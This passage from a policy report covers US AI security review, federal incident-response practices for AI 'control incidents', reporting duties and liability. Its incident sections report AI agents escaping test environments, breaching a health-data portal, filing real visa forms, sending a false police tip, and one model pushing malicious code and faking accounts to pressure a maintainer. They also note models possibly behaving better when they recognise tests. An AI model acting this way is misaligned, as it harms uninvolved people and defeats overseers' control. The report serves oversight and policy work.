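A developer should bring evidence about both the model's raw ability and the strength of its safeguards, along with a plan for fixing a bypass quickly. Fable 5 got into trouble because of reports that people could get past its safeguards, which a benchmark of cyber ability might not measure. Anthropic got its models back after working with the government to strengthen their security.

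Companies also need to allow time for the review when they schedule a launch. Suppose a company wants to give partners the model on 15 February and launch it on 1 March. A full 30-day review would have to begin on 16 January, with a version close to the final one. If the review found a serious flaw in its last week, the company would have almost no time to fix it and retest. De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. The company would be wise not to announce a launch date until the review is over.

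The model also has to stay secure while officials have it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about several models could attract attackers. Before handing anything over, a developer should settle where the model will run, who can copy it, and when the government will delete its test records.

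Finally, a developer can prepare for the review to fail. Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't separate foreign nationals from the rest. A company that had verified the nationality of its business customers' staff might keep some of them connected under a similar order. Checking the nationality of a public chatbot's millions of users would be expensive and intrusive, so the realistic plan there is to keep an older model ready.

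Customers also need a fallback. The bank in the earlier sections runs its own copy of an open-weight model, so an order to the developer can't switch it off. If the bank had used Fable 5 instead, it would have lost its assistant in June without warning. A bank that relies on a model like Fable 5 should know which other model could do the job.

### A baseline only some firms can see

The framework may work as a rough baseline for the few companies in the process. They know what officials ask for and may learn their results, though the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Repeated conversations with the NSA's specialists could teach them a good deal about where the limit is.

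Smaller developers can't prepare in the same way. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that secrecy gives large firms a head start, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from left and right that wants the framework published. A start-up may not need a review today, but if its next model is unexpectedly good at hacking, the company will have to decide whether to opt into a review whose terms it hasn't read.

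The review is even less useful to a customer. A bank can write a NIST control into a contract and send someone to check it, but it can't require a supplier to meet a classified threshold. No public list shows which models have gone through the review or what the government found. The bank also can't easily become a trusted partner, because nobody has published the criteria. About 100 organisations had early access by August, according to De Mooy.

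People outside the review may still benefit from it. If the NSA finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, every user is safer, including those who never hear of the test. But users can't rely on this protection, since they don't know whether a given model was reviewed. The protection may also be brief, because the framework doesn't cover open-weight models, which have lately been only months behind at hacking.

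One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. Such sharing has continued in at least one case, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders have learned more about that model's hacking ability from UK AISI's published results than from the American review.

Some proposed fixes would keep the test itself secret. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model, an appeals process, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and with what outcome. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres take no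 money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they could resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

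## Preparing for and reporting an AI incident

An AI agent can do damage during pre-release testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes.

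On 16 October the US government responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), in which NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices. CAISI wrote NIST's part. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also suit organisations that deploy such agents, as the bank would if it let its assistant send emails and update loan files.

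### Attacks on AI and harm done by AI

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, dates from 2004. Early versions helped organisations set up a response team from nothing, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). Revision 3, from April 2025, makes incident response part of everyday cybersecurity and divides the work among the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. As Executive Gov (2025) explains, the govern, identify and protect functions help an organisation prevent, prepare for and learn from incidents. The detect, respond and recover functions cover finding an incident, dealing with it and telling people about it. NIST intends the guide to reduce both the number of incidents and the damage they do.

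CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and includes checklists of what to report, such as which systems an attack affected and how the company noticed it. CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through what they would do at each stage of an invented attack. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

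Both documents deal with attacks, so either would be useful if someone stole the bank's fine-tuned model. Neither was written for cases where the AI system works exactly as its owner configured it and harms someone else.

NIST took up this gap at a workshop on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, someone attacks the AI system, for example by poisoning its data or stealing the model. In the second, the AI system causes the harm, either because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions. Examples of the second include a criminal using a model to plan a break-in and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. At the same workshop, Nelson asked which incidents justify new guidance. If a criminal uses AI only to write a better phishing email, the company that receives it may not need to respond differently.

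More than 400 people took part, and NIST published their views in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining tasks, including updating SP 800-61, writing new material for model developers, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. The last of these would help the bank. If its agent misbehaves, the bank has the logs but the model's developer knows far more about the model, and neither can investigate properly alone. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, told the workshop that few organisations are prepared to respond when AI fails.

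### What counts as a control incident

The October practices cover one part of the second category. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. A control incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the organisation is affected.

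"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes agent hijacking, in which the attacker's hidden text is an instruction, and the behaviour of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but a control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes a payment or contacts a stranger without permission.

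A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. At the bank, the categories might work like this:

| Event | Category |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an applicant's bank statement makes the agent email out another customer's file | Cybersecurity incident |
| The agent finds a stray password and uses it to open files it was told to leave alone, because this finishes the task faster | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
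| The agent tries the password, but the bank's software blocks it | Control near-miss |
| The agent orders credit reports on an applicant's relatives, which nobody asked for | Control incident |

The bank may not know at first which of these it is facing. An agent that emails out a customer's file looks the same whether a hidden instruction or its own error caused it. It therefore makes sense to stop the agent before classifying the event.

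The agencies set no threshold for "significant" in their definition, and instead ask organisations to write their own criteria and severity scores. They list incident severity scoring as an area for future work. The agencies' texts are also somewhat inconsistent. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer relying on the press release might not record an agent that disabled a safeguard inside the company's own network, although the full definition covers it.

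### Preparing for an incident

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation gets two practices.

The first is to build technical controls. Some, such as least privilege, also appear in the advice on agents, while others are more specific to testing. Developers should use each test environment once and discard it where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for its next run. They should stop agents from communicating with one another except through intended channels. They should find and close any route by which an agent could copy the model's weights or run the model unobserved. An agent should reach the network only through a monitored gateway and, if possible, only at addresses on an approved list.

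NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their environment. Attackers often fail to notice a company's misconfigured server for months, but in a test of hacking ability, the agent is a capable attacker that is already inside the environment and has been told to look for weaknesses. The router error in UK AISI's Zero Energy range, described in the section on published evaluations, shows that careful designers can miss such mistakes.

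The second practice is to prepare the staff. Besides setting criteria for incidents, a developer should run drills, work with independent auditors, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has done something to them. This last measure is cheap and easy to overlook. The owner of a small website who notices strange traffic from an AI company needs an address to write to, and someone at the company needs to read the messages.

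Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than established incident response firms. These firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, but may have little experience of working out why a language model acted as it did.

### From detection to recovery

The third and fourth practices deal with monitoring. Developers should watch for unexpected activity by the agent and in the computers and networks around it. They should also check that their monitoring works and protect it from interference. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this, because the agents produce more data than people can read. Human reviewers can still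 examine cases that an automated monitor flags as suspicious, along with a random sample of the rest to see what it misses.

The fifth practice is to collect, keep and analyse the evidence after an incident. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that this involves keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstructing what the agent did, and analysing the root cause. This needs some planning because it conflicts with discarding each test environment after use, which destroys the evidence unless the developer has already copied the logs elsewhere.

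The sixth practice is to limit the harm and shut the agent down. Developers should decide beforehand what would justify stopping a test, since the person on duty may hesitate to end an expensive run. The agencies want senior executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The seventh practice, the only one for recovery, is to check and strengthen containment before the agent runs again. After an ordinary cyber attack, a company can usually remove the intruder, fix the flaw and restore its systems from a clean backup. But restoring a model from a backup also restores whatever tendency caused the trouble. The developer can retrain the model but may not know for some time whether the retraining worked, so the model needs stronger limits in the meantime.

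### Whom to tell, how soon, and what to publish

The last three practices cover reporting. Developers should coordinate with the people and organisations an incident affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. They can notify the government through channels at NIST, the NSA and CISA, and Hoefer notes that these also accept reports of near-misses.

The White House has been more demanding about speed. A week before the practices came out, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for this. The task force also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

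Reporting an incident "immediately" can only mean reporting it as soon as somebody notices it, which may be long after it happened. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have removed most of the delay, while a strict reporting deadline would have shortened it only slightly.

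Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident. It harmed almost nobody, so a company that reported only serious harm would not have disclosed it. But it's useful for other developers to know that a broken test page can send an agent to the real one.

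An incident account that is useful to the public would include what the agent was supposed to do, what it did, which limit failed and what the company changed. It would also give the dates when the incident happened, when staff noticed it and when the affected people heard about it. Developers have good reason to leave out personal data and any unfixed software flaw. The dates can be embarrassing, but they are rarely sensitive in the same way.

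Companies have begun to develop their own reporting formats. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model pursues something other than what people intended, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If every developer uses its own categories, it will be hard to tell whether one company has more incidents than another or simply reports more of them.

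### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

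The breach happened four months before the practices came out, so we can use it to judge whether they would have helped, but not whether OpenAI complied with them. It was a cybersecurity incident for whoever runs the portal and, if nobody had instructed the agent to break in, also a control incident for OpenAI.

At the first stage, the practices would have had OpenAI limit the agent to approved addresses. This would have prevented the breach unless the portal was on the list. An agent researching on the open web can't work from a short list, so the monitored gateway matters more for it. The gateway could check for signs of an attack, such as repeated attempts to get past a login page. After detecting the breach, OpenAI would have had to stop the agent, preserve a record of what it did and what data it reached, and fix the failed limit before running the agent again.

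The eighth practice, on affected parties, would have led OpenAI to notify the portal's operator. The ninth, on notifying the government, might not have helped Australia at all, because its channels go to American agencies. A developer could tell the US government within the hour and still leave the Australian government uninformed. The agencies could fix this by asking developers to notify the government of any country where an incident has effects.

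The dates alone don't show what went wrong inside OpenAI. If its staff knew about the breach in June, they kept it from the victim for about three months. If they found it in September while searching old records, the monitoring failed, but they may have notified the victim promptly. A report should give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event, because late notification and failed monitoring need different remedies.

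Even a breach with minor effects is worth reporting quickly. If an agent found a way into the portal, a criminal could have found it too, and the operator would want to check whether one did. Many organisations delete detailed logs after a few months, so a late warning can arrive after the evidence is gone.

### UK AISI's own incident

A month later, UK AISI, one of the bodies that test AI for governments, had an incident itself during a cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

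The October practices closely fit this case because it involved a capable agent with reduced safeguards in an evaluation. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes such models as a particular concern of the guidance. The word "implicit" in the definition also matters, because attacking an uninvolved stranger is outside any reasonable understanding of the task, even when the operator has removed many of the explicit barriers by leaving the internet connected and turning off the safeguards.

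Restricting the agent to an approved list of addresses might not have stopped this attack. Agents that write software often need to download components from sites where volunteers maintain their projects, so a tester could easily have put such a site on the list. A gateway that allowed downloads but blocked uploads and account creation would have stopped the attack and still let the agent work.

Under the practices, developers should also give agents clear instructions about the limits of a task. UK AISI's investigation suggests that this alone won't help much. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An outright ban on attacking might have worked better than information about the target. But the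 model apparently knew it was doing wrong, so a barrier that doesn't rely on the model's judgment is more dependable.

UK AISI did much of the work in the later stages. The replays are a thorough root-cause analysis, and UK AISI published the results in October. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To judge the rest of the response, an outsider would need to know when UK AISI noticed the attack, when it stopped the model, and when it told the maintainer.

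Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also described the situation as a test more often. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when a situation looks like a test. UK AISI can't distinguish these explanations by counting attacks, so the replays don't establish that containment could safely be relaxed for the newer models.

In this case, UK AISI ran the test and then investigated what had happened. Because UK AISI is part of the British government, notifying the government would have meant reporting to colleagues. Anthropic's assessment provides a second view, but Anthropic made the model and has its own reputation to protect. The advice to work with independent auditors therefore applies at least as much to government testers as to companies.

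### Voluntary reporting or a legal duty

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, and that governments are demanding change.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it that way for now. The definitions are weeks old, and a legal duty would have to fix the meaning of words such as "significant" before anyone has much experience with them. Hoefer also points out that an honest report may reveal what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards fell short. Other developers can learn from these details, but plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use them. The White House seems to recognise the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, describes the task force as urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability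 of companies that report critical incidents.

But a voluntary system depends on the company that caused the incident to report it, and that company is often the only one that knows about it. The companies that volunteer reports are likely to have better monitoring and care more about their reputation for safety. Victims can't ask about a breach they haven't noticed. In the Medicare case, a voluntary system left a government unaware for months of a breach of its citizens' health insurance portal, or at least of a portal for health insurance data.

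After years of relying on voluntary reporting, Congress decided in 2022 to require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents. Operators would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment under the planned rule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026. A law on AI incidents could take as long, and AI agents would be very different by then.

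Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime for AI incidents. Thallam blames the summer's escapes on faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, rather than on models outwitting the people overseeing them. This strengthens the case for requiring incident reports, because if the causes are mostly ordinary, a regulator doesn't have to wait for a science of AI behaviour before asking companies for them.

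Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie each reporting duty to a public purpose. Applied to AI, this suggests different rules for different events. To warn a victim, a developer needs to send a few facts quickly, and there is little reason to leave that to its discretion. To help the whole industry learn, it needs to send a detailed account. This can come weeks later, and the developer will be more candid if the account carries less legal risk.

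Aviation already works roughly like this. In the United States, aircraft operators must report accidents to federal investigators immediately. Pilots can report their own mistakes and near-misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. An equivalent system for AI would require developers to notify any outsiders affected by a control incident, along with their governments, and would protect voluntary reports of near-misses. Hoefer cites research from GovAI, a think tank, that likewise recommends covering near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports.

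Such a duty would have covered the Medicare breach, the false police tip and UK AISI's test. But if the deadline ran from discovery, a developer that monitored its agents poorly would discover fewer incidents and have less to report. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by also requiring developers to keep logs and let an independent auditor search them.

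## Working out which expectations are binding, and on whom

None of the four bodies has issued a regulation on AI security, so if a company has to follow their guidance, the obligation comes from another source, such as a statute that names the guidance, an order to one of its customers, a contract, or a court's view of what a careful company would have done.

Three hypothetical firms illustrate how much the binding expectations vary. A cloud supplier sells federal civilian agencies a service that summarises documents with a language model. A Houston property manager with 120 employees uses a chatbot, built on a purchased model, to answer tenants and take rental applications. A frontier developer in San Francisco trains its own models and earns several billion dollars a year.

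### Federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information, including on systems that contractors run for it. It also requires agencies to follow NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires them to choose their security controls from SP 800-53. An AI system on the Department of Agriculture's network therefore needs the same baseline controls as the department's payroll system. NIST's AI overlays are unfinished and don't yet add to these requirements.

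CISA's directives are more specific. In section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave CISA 30 days to release binding operational directives that would speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA took eight. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires agencies to ask four questions about each known software flaw:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system from outside?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used?
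- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw if it is in the catalogue, the system is exposed, and an automated attack would give the attacker total control. The agency also has to check whether an intruder got in before the fix, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside. Agencies can leave low-risk flaws until later. They had to change their policies by 7 August 2026 and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December.

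The hurry is due to AI, which attackers can use to find and exploit flaws faster. But the directive covers AI systems only as it covers all software. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws for which no patch exists. That leaves out the bank's biggest worry, a model's general tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document.

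The order also asked CISA to use directives and other guidance to expand AI-based defensive tools and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This part of the order offers help to organisations outside the federal government but doesn't bind them.

Even an agency that is legally bound may not comply. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the 2021 directive that created the catalogue required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for missing a deadline. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors have found that agencies haven't taken required steps to secure industrial equipment. A coalition has responded by asking CISA for another directive.

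### From an agency to its cloud suppliers

BOD 26-04 doesn't bind contractors, but it affected some of them within a week. CISA told agencies to review their contracts and make sure companies running systems for them could meet the deadlines. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use against controls from SP 800-53, then rewrote its timetable.

FedRAMP had planned to make new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 16 June 2026, it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A supplier that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 if it follows a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. In November, FedRAMP was preparing to collect data on suppliers' progress.

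An executive order that places no requirements on cloud companies led, two weeks later, to a rule under which they can lose their federal customers. The rule is stricter than the directive in that a supplier has to assume attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. It is more flexible in that a supplier can sometimes postpone the full repair by first reducing the danger, for example by taking a server off the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) ties the rule to numbered controls in SP 800-53, so an assessor can check both together.

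CISA's later directives can reach suppliers in the same way. When a directive applies to cloud services, FedRAMP requires every certified supplier to report and passes the answers to agencies, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*.

FedRAMP also uses rewards. Since August 2025 it has given priority to conversational AI services that meet certain conditions, including a guarantee that whatever a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list in FedRAMP (2025). The conditions are optional, but a supplier that ignores them may reach federal buyers later than a rival that meets them.

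### Terms in federal contracts

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies to put certain terms in their contracts, such as a ban on using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. The memorandum binds agencies, and a supplier has to comply only with its own contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, wants to standardise some of these terms. After a first draft in March 2026, it proposed a revised clause in June for contracts in which a language model processes government data. According to the contracting news service PubKGroup, the clause's main requirements include government ownership of the data, a ban on using the data for training, limits on access, and notice of incidents within 72 hours. The clause exempts incidental uses and models built into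 ordinary commercial products.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's requirements would pass from the company that signs the contract down the whole supply chain. If the cloud supplier licenses its model from the San Francisco developer, the developer would have to accept the relevant terms even though it never signed a federal contract. It could refuse, but then the supplier would need another model.

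GSA had not adopted its proposed clause by 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Until GSA adopts the clause, companies are bound only if they agree to similar terms in a particular contract.

CAISI has a smaller role in purchasing. Under an agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), it helps GSA develop ways to test models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and buy AI tools. The work includes guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. The agreement sets no pass mark and imposes no requirements on suppliers. But if agencies start to request results from the same tests, a supplier that declines to provide them will probably lose sales.

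### Defence contracts

Since 2017, a standard contract clause has required defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to apply NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements derived largely from SP 800-53. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether they comply.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework has to draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible, and its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department then has to change its purchasing rules, or do something equivalent, so that contractors that develop,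 deploy, store or host AI for it must comply.

Congress also told the department to weigh these benefits against any slowing of AI development, and it set no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC took years to finalise after Congress called for it in the 2020 act. Until the department changes its rules, section 1513 doesn't require contractors to do anything.

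The Pentagon has since weakened the programme that the framework is supposed to extend. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), also called the Defense Department, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin in November, to lower costs for small firms. More than half of respondents to a later request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). For now, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and government-led evaluations.

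Self-assessment is a weaker check than an outside audit, but a false self-assessment carries legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, including controls from SP 800-171.

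Section 1532 of the act bans the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. The ban takes effect without any further standard. Section 6601 has the NSA write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but private companies won't have to follow that guidance unless one of the routes described here makes it binding.

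### What the states require

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, refers to NIST by name. It bans a short list of uses, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

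So following NIST isn't enough by itself. The company must also have found the problem, for example by reviewing its chatbot's answers. The defence covers only claims under this act, which has little to do with security. If a thief gets tenants' records out of the Houston firm's chatbot, the firm can't use this defence against the tenants' claims.

Since September 2025, a Texas law has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they keep a suitable cybersecurity programme. Victims can still recover their actual losses. The programme requirements grow with the firm's size, from little more than a password policy and staff training for firms with fewer than 20 employees to a recognised framework such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for those with 100 or more. A 2018 Ohio law goes further by giving companies with such programmes a defence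 against negligence claims over data breaches.

Colorado used to have the strongest link to NIST. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and offered a defence to those that followed the AI Risk Management Framework. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the NIST defence and mainly requires companies to tell people when software helps make important decisions about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer human review. Companies that adopted the framework to prepare for the 2024 act may still benefit from it in Texas.

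California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, and incorporate national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular standard.

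The developer does have to follow its own published framework, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The US AI Safety Institute's voluntary guide, for example, recommended requiring two people to approve access to the weights. If the developer commits to this in its framework, the attorney general can enforce it against that developer, but not against a rival that made no such commitment.

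After amendments agreed with the governor, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office to oversee large frontier developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Trump wants a single national policy. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients in June that the Justice Department had joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's earlier law. Pillsbury also described a new bipartisan draft bill that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws.

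An executive order can't repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but a bill that paired a moratorium with federal rules might fare differently. A developer that stopped complying with a state law in the hope of a federal override would take a considerable risk, because penalties could accumulate in the meantime.

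### Duties to report incidents

The October practices on control incidents ask companies to report voluntarily. Several laws and draft rules go further, but each covers only some incidents:

| Source | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
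| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A similar incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| Texas data breach law | Businesses holding sensitive personal data | Theft of that data | 60 days to tell victims; 30 days to tell the attorney general if it affects 250 or more Texans | In force |
| GSA clause | Suppliers of language models for government data | An incident affecting the service | 72 hours | Proposed |
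| CISA's rule for critical infrastructure | Infrastructure operators | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours or 24 hours | Not final |

California's definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a frontier model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so a developer would have to report a similar breach to California only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

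CISA's rule would put the reporting duty on a different party, the operator of the affected system. If a stray AI agent shut down a water company's billing, the water company would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not unless the rule also covered the developer's own systems. The operator would know what broke but might never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

Guidance could also gain legal weight through SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept reporting under a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of state reporting, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. The October practices would need much more precise deadlines to qualify.

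### How a guideline can matter in court

Suppose one of the bank's customers loses money because a hidden instruction made the AI agent email out his records. If he sues for negligence, he generally has to show that the bank owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused his loss. A guideline is mainly relevant to whether the bank took reasonable care. An expert witness can use it to explain what careful organisations do, but breaching it doesn't automatically make the bank negligent, because it isn't law.

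American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the bank could spend $20,000 to restrict the agent to verified email addresses, and this would fully prevent a hijacking that otherwise has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. Then P × L is $100,000, and the bank should have paid for the restriction. The guidance from CISA and its partners doesn't supply these numbers, but it would help the customer prove that the bank could have known about the danger and that a practical remedy existed.

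The bank could also defend itself by showing that it followed the government's guidance, which would help but not settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Following a guide from May 2026 may not be enough to protect the bank if the guide omits an attack that every security team knows about by December.

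Following NIST's flexible documents can create evidence against an organization. The bank that decided to tolerate one successful hidden instruction in 50 was following the AI Risk Management Framework when it recorded that decision. But any future claimant could use the signed record to prove that the bank knew about the risk and accepted it. The record would help the bank only if the bank had good reasons for its decision.

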